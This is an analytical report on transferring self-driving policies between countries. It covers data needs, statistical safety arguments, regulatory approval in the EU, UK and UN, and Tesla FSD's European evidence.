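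Collision rates are a less reliable guide here, because the tests were open-loop and the validation set has only about 6,000 samples for both cities together. SparseDrive's collision rate rose from 0.174% to 0.198% after ordinary fine-tuning on 5% of the Singapore data, but that increase corresponds to one or two samples at most, too few to show that fine-tuning on a little local data is dangerous.

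RoCA can adapt a network without any recorded paths from the new city by using its own predictions as the training targets. This reduced SparseDrive's error in Singapore to 0.711 m. The method helps with unfamiliar scenery, but it can't train a policy from Yonkers to stop turning right on red in New York City, because the targets come from a model that learned the Yonkers rule.

### Written rules and human ratings

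A traffic rule is usually a sentence or two in the law, but a policy that learns from recordings may need hundreds of examples to infer it. If the planning software uses a file of rules, as the ROS package does, adapting it takes as long as finding, writing and testing the rules that differ, and a rare rule need not take longer than a common one.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Reuters that Wayve should be able to enter new markets quickly because it doesn't have to map roads or write code for local quirks. Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the most advanced but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Nissan can't look up a particular Japanese rule in the system, so it has to test whether the system follows that rule.

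Language models might combine the two approaches. LLaDA, a system from 2024, uses one to look up the relevant part of the local traffic code and revise the car's plan. In principle, such a system needs the new country's traffic law but no driving data from there. At an unsigned junction in Munich, it would have to recognise that there are no signs, find the rule of priority to the right, apply it to the car approaching from the right, and turn "give way" into a safe path. If each step independently succeeded 95% of the time, all four would succeed only 81% of the time. The first step is especially awkward because, without a sign, the system has no obvious reason to consult the law. It would also miss unwritten customs such as the Pittsburgh left.

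In their 2025 concept for scaling automated driving, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues propose replacing the written rules with human judgement. A developer would start with a general policy trained in simulation with a full set of sensors. Experts from the target country would then watch the policy's planned paths in many scenes and rate each path from 0 to 1. The developer would train a second network, the reward model, to predict these ratings, and then train the policy further to produce paths with high predicted ratings. Finally, the developer would adapt the resulting national policy to each vehicle and its sensors.

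The ratings could cover law, custom and ethics together, so engineers would not have to turn each into a formula. Ullrich and colleagues argue that judging a path is easier than finding one, and that people without technical training could follow the process. Several manufacturers could share the same national reward model and split its cost. If a country changed its law, experts could rate the affected scenes again.

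However, a single number may not show why experts rated a path poorly. If they give 0.4 both to a path that brakes uncomfortably and to one that enters a bicycle street illegally, the policy may learn to break the law for a more comfortable ride. A reward model also has to generalise from the scenes that experts rated. If none of them contained a tram stop, its score for overtaking a stopped tram would be unreliable.

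The concept has no experimental results. Ullrich and colleagues explain that there is no baseline for measuring the efficiency gain. They also leave open how many scenes and paths a valid reward model would need, what it would cost and who would be responsible for it. They suggest that similar countries, such as those in the European Union, could share one model, but they do not settle how to assess similarity. Their proposal therefore needs a generalisation distance to determine how many national models to build.

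### Waymo's preparation for London

Waymo adapts its system in a longer sequence of steps. In October 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that it intended to offer driverless rides in London in 2026. It first tested its cars on a closed course while local professionals drove them by hand for tens of thousands of miles on London's roads. The recordings helped its engineers train the system in a simulated London. On 14 April 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the next step, autonomous driving on public roads with trained specialists behind the wheel.

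The system has to learn to handle some road features that are rare or absent in America. Eastern Eye mentions zebra crossings with Belisha beacons, flashing yellow globes on striped poles, where drivers and pedestrians often rely on eye contact. The cars have changed less. Waymo fits left-hand-drive Jaguars with its equipment in America and ships them to Britain, so the sensors can stay in the same positions as on its American cars.

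If the manual driving came to 50,000 miles at an average of 15 miles per hour, it took more than 3,300 hours, over six times the 500 hours of American data that Wayve reported using. London is not necessarily six times as far from Waymo's policy as America was from Wayve's, because the two figures cover different work. Waymo is preparing a driverless service and may have used some of its miles for maps, simulation and testing. Wayve's figure covers only training data, not the driving needed to check the result.

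Waymo says its approach ensures that the system "safely generalises to new environments", and cites 170 million driverless miles in the United States with 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same places. These data are much stronger than any company has published about a foreign country, but they come only from the United States. Khastgir, quoted in University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, warned that technology tested elsewhere "cannot simply be assumed to be ready for London". Waymo's preparation follows the same principle, and in September, Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) still listed the company among those getting ready to carry paying passengers in London.

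Waymo plans to begin in Germany in much the same way, by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). If some of what the system learned in London also applies in Germany, such as how European cyclists behave, adapting to the second European country should take less work than adapting to the first. Waymo could test this by reporting how much local driving it needed in each.

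### What the hours leave out

How much additional training a policy needs in a new country depends on its earlier training as much as on the two countries involved. A policy trained only in Britain has to learn to drive on the right when it moves to Germany, unless it is trained in America first. The order of the countries can therefore change how much training each move takes, and a policy with data from 70 countries may need very little more for the next one. A developer who quotes 500 hours for an adaptation should also state what the policy had learned before.

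An hour of driving also provides more experience in some places than in others. Kendall told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco. If he is right, a policy encounters as many of them in one hour in London as in ten hours in San Francisco. Developers can also select the most useful recordings, as RoCA does. A hundred selected hours may come from thousands of hours of driving, so the developer should report both the hours selected and the hours driven.

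A more serious problem is that a policy can recover its average score without learning a rare rule. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Britain has no such rule. Suppose a policy from Britain needs one intervention every 20 hours at home. After 500 hours of American data it does equally well in ordinary traffic, but it drives past every stopped school bus, which it encounters once every 200 hours. Its intervention rate is then

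1/20 + 1/200 = 0.055 per hour,

or one every 18 hours. The policy has recovered 91% of its home performance, measured by the time between interventions, and still fails every time at a rule that protects children.

The 500 hours of training data would contain only two or three such buses on average. If one appeared only every 500 hours on average, there would be a 37% chance of the data containing none. Collecting more hours at random would fix this slowly, so the developer could instead search other companies' recordings for school buses, simulate the buses, or write the rule into a layer that checks the policy's plans.

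It would therefore be better to measure the cost separately for each rule. If n_r is the amount of data after which the policy follows rule r reliably enough, then

adaptation cost = largest n_r among the rules that matter for safety.

A policy might learn to keep right with 20 hours of data and to handle four-way stops with 100, but need 5,000 for school buses. Adapting it would then take 5,000 hours of data, even if its average score recovered after 500. EV Magazine reports that Wayve separately tested how well its policy handled four-way stops, right turns on red and merging from short on-ramps, and that the pass rates increased significantly between 10 and 500 hours of data. But the article doesn't give the final pass rates, and all three situations are common in America, so the policy had many chances to learn them.

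## When the distance is small enough to deploy

A developer who wants to rely on a policy's safety record in another country needs an argument that connects the record to the new roads. It could run as follows:

1. In the source country, the policy fails at most R_S times per kilometre.
2. The target country differs from the source country by at most d in the features that matter to the policy.
3. Each unit of distance adds at most L failures per kilometre.
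4. The risk in the target country is therefore at most R_S + L × d, which is below the acceptable limit, R_max.

Rearranging the last step gives the largest distance at which the developer may deploy:

d ≤ (R_max − R_S) / L.

Suppose the policy fails once per million kilometres at home, the limit is three failures per million kilometres, and each unit of distance adds at most ten more (L = 10). The largest acceptable distance is (3 − 1) / 10 = 0.2. At a distance of 0.3, the policy could fail four times per million kilometres, which exceeds the limit. This calculation is simple arithmetic, so the strength of the argument depends on the home record, the distance, the value of L and the choice of limit.

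### Whether the assumptions hold

A policy's safety record in the source country includes only what that country defines as failures. The policy from Yonkers has a clean record at red lights because Yonkers allows the turns that New York City forbids. Comparisons with human drivers also depend on the country. A policy with 5 injury crashes per million kilometres is twice as safe as drivers in a source country who have 10, but at the same rate it would be more dangerous than drivers in a target country who have 4.

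The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving cars, notes that Waymo's crash figures come from deployments in the US, not the UK, and are specific to one operator.

The developer can partly answer this objection by rescoring the home recordings under the target country's rules and comparing the result with the target country's drivers. A search of the Yonkers recordings would find every turn on red, and each would count as a violation in New York City. But rescoring cannot show how the policy would behave in situations the recordings don't contain.

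The distance may also leave out features that matter. Predictions based on three features chosen from American images, for example, overestimated how well pedestrians would be detected in Germany. However, the developer doesn't need to know every relevant feature if the distance has correctly predicted the results of earlier moves. Suppose its predictions for ten countries were all within two points of the measured score. If the eleventh country is no more unusual than the others, the chance that its prediction has the largest error is only 1 in 11. Lowering that chance to 5% would take 19 earlier countries, which is more than most developers have. A company that enters the easiest markets first also cannot assume that the next country will be typical.

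The value of L is the weakest part, because it depends on performance falling gradually as distance grows. This may be roughly true of lighting or traffic density over a limited range. In Sikar and Garcez's simulation, for example, steering survived small changes in brightness and broke down under large ones. But d is zero between Yonkers and New York City, so L × d is zero for any L, yet the policy runs red lights.

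### A separate check for each rule

The developer can repair part of this by taking the differing rules out of the distance and testing each one. The limit on risk then becomes

risk abroad ≤ R_S + L × d + Σ q_r × f_r × s_r,

where the sum covers every rule r that differs. Here q_r is how often the policy meets a situation governed by the rule, per kilometre, f_r is an upper limit on the share of those situations in which it breaks the rule, and s_r is the share of violations that lead to the kind of failure being counted, such as an injury crash.

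Take the British policy that has to learn priority to the right in Munich. Suppose it meets a car from the right at an unsigned junction once every 5 km, and one failure to yield in 1,000 injures someone. If the developer wants this rule to add no more than one injury crash per million kilometres, then

f ≤ 0.000001 / (0.2 × 0.001) = 0.005,

so the policy may fail to yield at most once in 200 encounters. The developer can test this directly, without any theory of how far Munich is from Birmingham.

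The method leaves out unwritten customs, such as the Pittsburgh left, unless someone lists them. The tests also have to cover the conditions in which each rule applies, since a policy that yields in daylight may not detect the other car at night. The share of violations that cause injuries, s_r, may be hard to estimate because it depends on how alert local drivers are.

### How much local driving could replace the argument

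A developer could also ignore the home record and simply drive in the target country until the results are good enough. Let p be the probability of a failure in any one kilometre. If the kilometres are independent, the probability of driving n kilometres without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This equals 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a failure-free run would therefore happen less than 5% of the time. This gives the rule of three:

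95% upper limit on the failure rate = 3 / n.

A million kilometres without a failure gives a limit of three failures per million kilometres, or one every 333,000 km. The limit rises to 4.7 per million if the policy fails once in that distance, and to 6.3 if it fails twice.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a policy with a rate above the limit would have failed during the test at least 95% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. The probability that a policy is safe after passing also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

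Good policies can fail this test too. To have a 90% chance of driving a million kilometres without a failure, a policy must fail no more than once every 9.5 million kilometres on average. That failure rate is about 1/28 of the limit the test establishes.

The best-known application of this reasoning to automated cars is by Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the RAND study used classical statistics to work out how many miles a car must drive to support a given claim about its reliability. For deaths, the distances are enormous. The European Commission suggests in a footnote to its 2022 regulation that manufacturers could aim for 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. By the rule of three, a developer would need

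3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

of driving without a death to show this. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years. At an average of 40 km/h, it would cover 1.2 billion kilometres. Zhao and colleagues mention a possible future target of 10⁻¹⁰ fatal events per mile, which would take 30 billion miles.

These calculations assume a constant failure rate, which Zhao and colleagues associate with a finished version of the software in unchanging conditions. Strictly, a developer who updates the policy every month would have to restart the count each time or show that the update did no harm. The kilometres counted also have to resemble those the policy will drive in service, because a million kilometres of motorway driving provide no evidence about how the policy handles school buses.

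More frequent events take much less driving to measure. If the limit is one injury crash per million kilometres, three million kilometres without one are enough, and 100 cars that each drive 200 km a day would cover that in five months. But the developer has to assume that a policy with few injury crashes also causes few deaths. The ratio of deaths to injury crashes may differ between countries, for instance if one has faster rural roads. Interventions by safety drivers are more frequent still, but Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on an extrapolated trend in interventions.

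The rule of three also applies to encounters instead of kilometres. To show that the British policy fails to yield in Munich at most once in 200 encounters, the developer needs 3 / 0.005 = 600 encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 5 km, this takes 3,000 km, which one car could drive in a few weeks. The same test for the American school-bus rule, at one bus every 200 hours, would take 120,000 hours on ordinary roads, so the developer would have to stage the encounters on a test track or in simulation. Local driving can therefore replace the distance argument for common rules and minor crashes, but it can hardly do so for rare rules or deaths.

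### Counting the record from home

The developer needs less local driving if the home record counts as partial evidence. Suppose that the policy has driven m kilometres at home and n abroad without a failure, and that the developer counts each kilometre at home as w kilometres abroad. The upper limit is then

3 / (n + w × m).

A weight of 1 treats the two countries as identical, and a weight of 0 ignores the home record. The weight should fall as the generalisation distance grows, but there is no established formula for calculating the weight from the distance.

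A weight that is too high can hide a serious problem. Suppose the policy has driven 100 million km at home without a failure, but abroad an unfamiliar rule makes it fail once every 100,000 km. If it drives 100,000 km there and fails once, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7.

| Weight of the home record | Calculated upper limit abroad |
|---|---|
| 0 | One failure every 21,000 km |
| 0.01 | One failure every 232,000 km |
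| 0.1 | One failure every 2.1 million km |
| 1 | One failure every 21 million km |

Only the first limit is high enough to include the true rate. Even when the home record counts for 1%, the limit is less than half the true rate. If the home record counted in full (a weight of 1), the average failure rate across both countries would not reach half the true rate until the policy had driven 100 million kilometres abroad and failed about 1,000 times there.

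In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution describing what the assessor believes about the failure rate before the new test. Zhao and colleagues warn that a complete prior usually assumes more than the assessor knows. If the test then produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on those extra assumptions. In their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the policy fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result.

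Suppose that this assessor wants to show that the policy fails in at most 1 scenario in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts a probability of 80% on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and 20% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000. After n scenarios without a failure, the confidence is

C = 0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

This confidence reaches 95% after about 1,730 scenarios. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs only 830, and one who starts out 95% confident could approve the policy before it had driven in the target country. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount. But the method protects only against unjustified detail in the prior, so an overconfident assessor will still approve policies too early.

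*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the method to two sets of operating conditions. The assessor also states how confident they are that the new conditions are no worse for the policy than the old ones. In the paper's example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse.

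Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report 84.4% confidence after 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, using the same beliefs about failure rates as above. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises confidence to 89.9%. They calculate that those 1,000 scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds little because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

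The reported percentages seem too high for the stated assumptions. Without winter evidence, the formula above gives 82.7% for 200 scenarios. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios can raise this to only 84.7% under a prior that meets all the conditions. That prior assigns 70% probability to a policy that fails once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons, 10% to one that fails just over once in 1,000 in both, 10% to one that never fails in winter but fails just over once in 1,000 summer scenarios, and 10% to one that always fails in winter but only once in 10,000 summer scenarios. By these figures, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, so a long record elsewhere still reduces the local testing needed only slightly.

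The belief that the new conditions are no worse is harder to defend across a border. If New York City had fewer wet nights than Yonkers, a comparison of difficult scenarios would favour the move, even though the policy would run red lights on dry afternoons because the traffic rules differ. The assessor would have to compare those rules too before stating any confidence.

### What assurance methods and authorities require

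AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine-learning components, starts by defining where the component will be used. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that a safety claim holds only for a stated system, role, environment and set of hazards. The developer then completes five other stages: setting safety requirements for the component, justifying the data, training the model, verifying it on new inputs, and checking that it still meets the requirements in the complete system. Each stage produces evidence for the safety case's written argument.

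Paterson and colleagues use the example of a program that finds and classifies road signs. It might confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign, or apply a sign meant for vehicles leaving the motorway to those staying on it. If the developer takes this program to Germany, the environment defined in the first stage of AMLAS changes, so the requirements, data and tests all need review. AMLAS saves effort by providing templates with blanks for the details of each system, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing a safety argument inappropriately can be dangerous. Changing only the name of the country would be an example of such reuse. AMLAS is mainly for components trained on labelled examples, such as object detectors, so it may need adapting for a policy that handles the whole driving task.

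Britain's draft principles are more explicit about moving a driving system between countries. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must take the principles into account when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The proposed standard is a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The tenth principle requires developers to design vehicles for the "specificities of the territory where they will operate". If developers compare a vehicle with human drivers, the data must come from comparable places and circumstances, and must sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A comparison with American drivers would therefore need considerable justification.

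The Department for Transport considered but rejected a numerical standard, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Early deployments will be too small and too local to produce statistically significant results, and crash rates vary between types of road. Collision figures will also come too late, because the minister must decide before the vehicles are in general use. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026.

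The EU's binding 2022 regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Some of its requirements are the same in every country. For instance, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h or less. A test of this in Germany is also useful evidence for Portugal, provided the streets and light are similar. But the regulation also requires a car to obey the traffic rules of the country where it operates, so the correct result of the same test can differ between countries.

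The regulation leaves open whether an ODD must name places, but guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre largely settles the question. According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the manufacturer chooses how to define the ODD and must justify the choice to the approval authority. Whichever definition it chooses, its evidence must show that the system meets all the requirements in the actual locations. If the manufacturer adds a location, the authority has to amend the approval, possibly after further tests.

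The authority must also assess evidence of compliance with traffic rules for every member state in the ODD, but it doesn't have to run tests in each one. The manufacturer will run most of the tests, and the authority chooses which to witness or repeat. Ciuffo and colleagues add that once a system is approved, nobody should need to verify again that it can drive safely in the approved locations. Local transport authorities may set conditions for a taxi or bus service, as long as these don't duplicate or conflict with the regulation. The guidance is voluntary, and the regulation takes precedence where the two conflict. Tesla's supervised system came to Europe by a separate route, through a Dutch approval that other EU countries can recognise.

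The draft UN Regulation on automated driving systems was not yet in force in early December 2026, because governments had until the end of January 2027 to object. Even after its adoption, it will not bind a country that has notified the United Nations that it disagrees. A parallel global technical regulation covers countries with a different vehicle approval system, such as the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, each participating country is expected to begin incorporating some or all of such a regulation into its own law, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

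Both sets of UN rules require a safety case. A co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to negotiation reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft global regulation also requires manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather and traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists a document on how to interpret the rules, including the structure of the safety case, on the agenda of a UN session in November.

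Neither the British draft nor the EU's performance requirements and guidance set a maximum distance between the country of development and the country of deployment, and the published descriptions of the UN rules mention none. The closest equivalent is the EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, but it limits risk rather than distance, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The authorities instead ask for evidence about the place where the car will drive. A developer could use a distance to decide which evidence to collect, or to argue that some results from home still apply, but would have to persuade the authority that the distance is meaningful.

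### Restricted areas and staged release

A developer who cannot show that the whole target country is close enough can start with a part of it that is. In the earlier example with three road conditions, the policy failed 0.44 times per 1,000 km at home and 1.69 times abroad, mostly at unmarked junctions. If the developer keeps the car away from those junctions and leaves the rest of the mix unchanged, the expected rate abroad is

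(0.40 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 1) / 0.85 = 0.58.

This removes most of the added risk. It also removes the uncertainty about priority to the right, because the car no longer encounters situations where that rule applies. However, routes are longer, and the car cannot reach some addresses.

EU law already restricts fully automated vehicles in this way. The 2022 regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a predefined route between fixed points, or in a car park. The car must recognise when it is about to leave its ODD and stop safely if it reaches the boundary. A car can check a map boundary fairly reliably, but a limit such as "no unfamiliar situations" is harder to enforce, because a detector for unfamiliar scenes will miss a rule change that leaves the scene looking normal.

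The EU also limits the number of driverless vehicles. Under the scheme that has allowed them onto the market since 2022, manufacturers can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting this limit, starting with automated parking. It caps the speed of such systems at 30 km/h and adds tests for yielding and for objects hidden behind bends and ramps. The Commission has thus begun with a use in which speeds are low and differences between countries probably matter least.

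Within a country, the rule of three can help set the size of each stage. Suppose the policy has driven a million kilometres in one district with a safety driver, who never had to prevent a crash. The rule then gives an upper limit of three per million kilometres for the rate of crashes that a driver would need to prevent. If the developer removes the driver for the next 100,000 km in the same district, the expected number of crashes is at most 0.3. At that rate, two or more crashes would occur less than 4% of the time, so after a second crash the developer should put the safety drivers back and look for the cause. If the first stage had covered only 100,000 km, the expected number of crashes in the same step could be as high as three.

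Expanding to a new district raises the same problem as moving to a new country, on a smaller scale. The district may have more cyclists, or the first tram stop the policy has encountered, so the developer has to compare it with the districts already covered and test whatever is new. The million kilometres driven in the old district count fully as evidence for the new one only if nothing relevant is different.

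Deploying in small stages limits the harm but also the evidence. A year-long trial with 15 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would produce about 55,000 hours of driving. If there were no fatal crashes, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be one every 18,000 hours, about 550 times the EU's indicative figure. Such a trial can reveal a common mistake, such as turning on red. But a developer who then expands to thousands of cars is relying mostly on evidence from elsewhere to show that they will rarely kill anyone.

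## Tesla's supervised driving system outside the United States

Tesla's driving system is the best-documented recent example of one policy moving to several countries. Tesla launched it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. It can steer, brake, change lanes and turn at junctions, but it is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, states that a car with the system "is not self-driving".

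### From one approval to the whole EU

UN Regulation 171, the existing rule for this kind of driver assistance, does not permit several things that FSD does. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law lets a member state approve technology that existing rules don't permit if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. Tesla asked for five exemptions. One would let the car start manoeuvres by itself on city streets without asking the driver to hold the wheel. Another would let it exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

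The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026. The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries can recognise it individually. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium were the next to do so, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium* (2026), and by early December nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands.

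Approval for the whole EU needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The vote could take place on 15 December 2026. The responsible committee had discussed the system at two meetings without voting, as Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. France had been one of the main critics, but its transport minister announced on 4 December that the country would vote in favour. A rejection would also invalidate the national approvals, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

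A country that recognises the Dutch approval assumes that its own roads are similar enough to the roads where RDW and Tesla tested the system. The European Transport Safety Council's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects to basing EU-wide approval on a single country's decision.

### What the Dutch authority compared

RDW tested FSD for more than 18 months. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW spent over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads and completed more than 1,000 test runs, some in busy city traffic or extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe. It compared the test cars with recent Teslas that meet European safety rules but do not have FSD. RDW's data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed its statistics.

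This comparison did not depend on FSD's much longer American record, so RDW did not have to decide how well performance on American roads predicts performance in Europe. But it treated Europe as one place, even though a good result on Spanish motorways is weak evidence of how the system will perform on Belgian side streets.

RDW concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. As with any supervised system, this conclusion applies to the policy and its driver together. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, which should help it notice problems that the tests missed.

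### The American record and the European test cars

Tesla's evidence for European regulators begins with data from North America, where owners drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD in the first ten months of 2025. The table shows major collisions per million miles. "Manual" means a person was driving a Tesla with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

| Type of road | Manual, North America | FSD, North America | Manual, Europe |
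|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.213 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Other main roads | 0.459 | 0.144 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector streets | 0.760 | 0.383 | 0.454 |
| Local streets | 0.999 | 0.597 | 0.619 |

On North American highways, cars using FSD had 45% fewer major collisions than cars with a person driving. But European drivers already have a highway collision rate as low as FSD's in North America, so FSD would be no improvement in Europe if it had the same rate there. On local streets, FSD's advantage shrinks from 40% over North American drivers to 4% over European drivers, and a 4% difference could easily be due to chance.

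Even this comparison assumes that FSD would have the same collision rate on both continents. Its rate might fall in Europe, because whatever makes European roads safer for people may also help the policy. It might also rise, because the signs and rules are different.

Tesla's test drivers covered 994,000 miles with FSD in Europe without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. That distance is too short to show much, because at the European rates in the table, ordinary Tesla owners driving by hand would have had only 0.25 major collisions over the same distance and mix of roads. Tesla's trained operators also drove 1.95 million miles by hand in Europe without a collision.

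Tesla drove those miles to collect training and validation data for the network, so FSD's European results are not zero-shot. At an average of 50 km/h, the manual driving took about 63,000 hours, more than 100 times the 500 hours of American data that Wayve reported using. Tesla hasn't shown how performance changed as the data grew, so its policy may have needed less.

Automatic emergency braking, which intervenes when a crash seems imminent, gives a more direct comparison because it happens often enough to measure with the same system on both continents. These are the rates per million miles.

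| Type of road | FSD, North America | FSD, Europe | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 31 | 8 | 119 | 113 |
| Other main roads | 34 | 7 | 176 | 304 |
| Urban collector streets | 44 | 119 | 231 | 454 |
| Local streets | 56 | 683 | 344 | 654 |

On highways and other main roads, FSD needed emergency braking less often in Europe than in North America. On local streets, it needed emergency braking 12 times as often in Europe, while the rate for human drivers nearly doubled, so FSD lost its large advantage over people on these streets. Tesla's summary reports a reduction of 77% to 97% in Europe compared with manual driving, but its detailed results show a reduction of about 70% on urban collector streets and a slight increase on local streets.

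The pattern suggests that FSD transferred well to large roads and badly to small ones, but differences between the drivers may explain part of it. The European figures come from test drivers whom Tesla had told to intervene as little as possible, whereas American owners could take over before the emergency brake acted. The rate for local streets is also based on only 37 events in 54,000 miles, driven with several versions of the software. Tesla gives a 95% confidence interval of 481 to 941 events per million miles. Even the lower end is more than eight times the North American rate, although the interval may be too narrow because the events were clustered.

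Tesla also drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome, 611 times in all. It scored each traffic light, roundabout, crossing or similar feature as a separate test, and counted a failure if the safety driver had to take over. FSD passed 99% of about 233,000 tests, and Tesla considered none of the failures safety-critical.

With about 380 tests in each run, a 99% pass rate means an average of 3.7 failures per run, or one every 10 km. Drivers may have intervened less often, because one intervention could count as a failure for both an intersection and its traffic light. Tesla deliberately chose difficult routes, so the failure rate on ordinary journeys is probably lower.

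The network had not trained on these routes, but Tesla had collected training data in at least five of the six countries, so the tests measured how well FSD handled new streets more than how well it handled new countries. FSD yielded correctly to trams in all 1,181 tests, but it passed only 93% of tests at stop signs and 93% of tests of keeping out of bus lanes. The daytime results appear to list the cities separately. FSD failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests in one city and none of 252 in another, a difference that a pass rate for Europe as a whole does not show.

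Seven independent traffic-safety researchers strongly criticised Tesla's studies after Reuters asked them to examine the work (*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech*, Claims Journal, 2026). They found the distance driven in Europe too short for a meaningful comparison of crash rates. Tesla had instead compared emergency braking, hard cornering, rapid acceleration, honking and the use of indicators. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor measures of danger. They said hard braking can be a better measure, but its relation to crash rates is not well established. They also questioned the use of professional drivers, and all seven said the study gave no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

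Reuters also reviewed correspondence in which Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's examination less intensive. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions. RDW replied that it assesses all manufacturers' systems "objectively and independently" and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of the process.

### No motorway collisions in 16.6 million kilometres

After the Dutch approval, Tesla could collect data from ordinary European owners. Its first figures cover 10 April to 5 June 2026, according to Tesla Oracle's *Belgium approves Tesla FSD*. Live in the Future, a news site, lists them by road type.

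| Road | Distance with FSD | Collisions with FSD | Manual distance | Manual collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 16.6 million km | 0 | 158.7 million km | 33 |
| Other roads | 7.0 million km | 3 | 152.9 million km | 109 |

If FSD had the same motorway collision rate as manual driving, then

expected collisions = 33 × 16.6 / 158.7 = 3.45

probability of none = e^(−3.45) = 0.03.

The manual rate is based on only 33 collisions, and allowing for the uncertainty in it raises the probability to about 4%. So the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, if the two groups of journeys were otherwise alike.

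On other roads, manual driving at the same rate would have led to 5.0 collisions, compared with 3 for FSD. Three or fewer would occur by chance about 27% of the time, so these figures don't show that FSD was safer on the roads where junctions, cyclists and local rules matter most.

Tesla's headline figure, 3.5 times fewer collisions with FSD, combines motorways and other roads. But motorways have fewer collisions per kilometre, and they made up 70% of the FSD distance compared with 51% of the manual distance. Applying the manual collision rates to FSD's mix of roads gives 8.4 expected collisions, which lowers the ratio to 2.8.

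The journeys probably differed in other ways too. Drivers choose when to turn FSD on, and may prefer light traffic and good weather. Tesla acknowledges that its earlier fleet studies did not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Vasquez, in *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report*, points out that the sample covers two months of early adopters. They may drive more carefully than other Tesla owners, with or without FSD, and the system's monitoring keeps them attentive. The result also depends on whether Tesla attributes a crash to FSD when the driver takes over just before it.

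RDW gives a similar distance, about 24 million km by nearly 40,000 cars, and reports no "relevant incidents". Tesla's figures include three collisions over almost the same distance, so RDW either did not consider them relevant or counted differently. Comparing countries would require regulators to publish which incidents they count.

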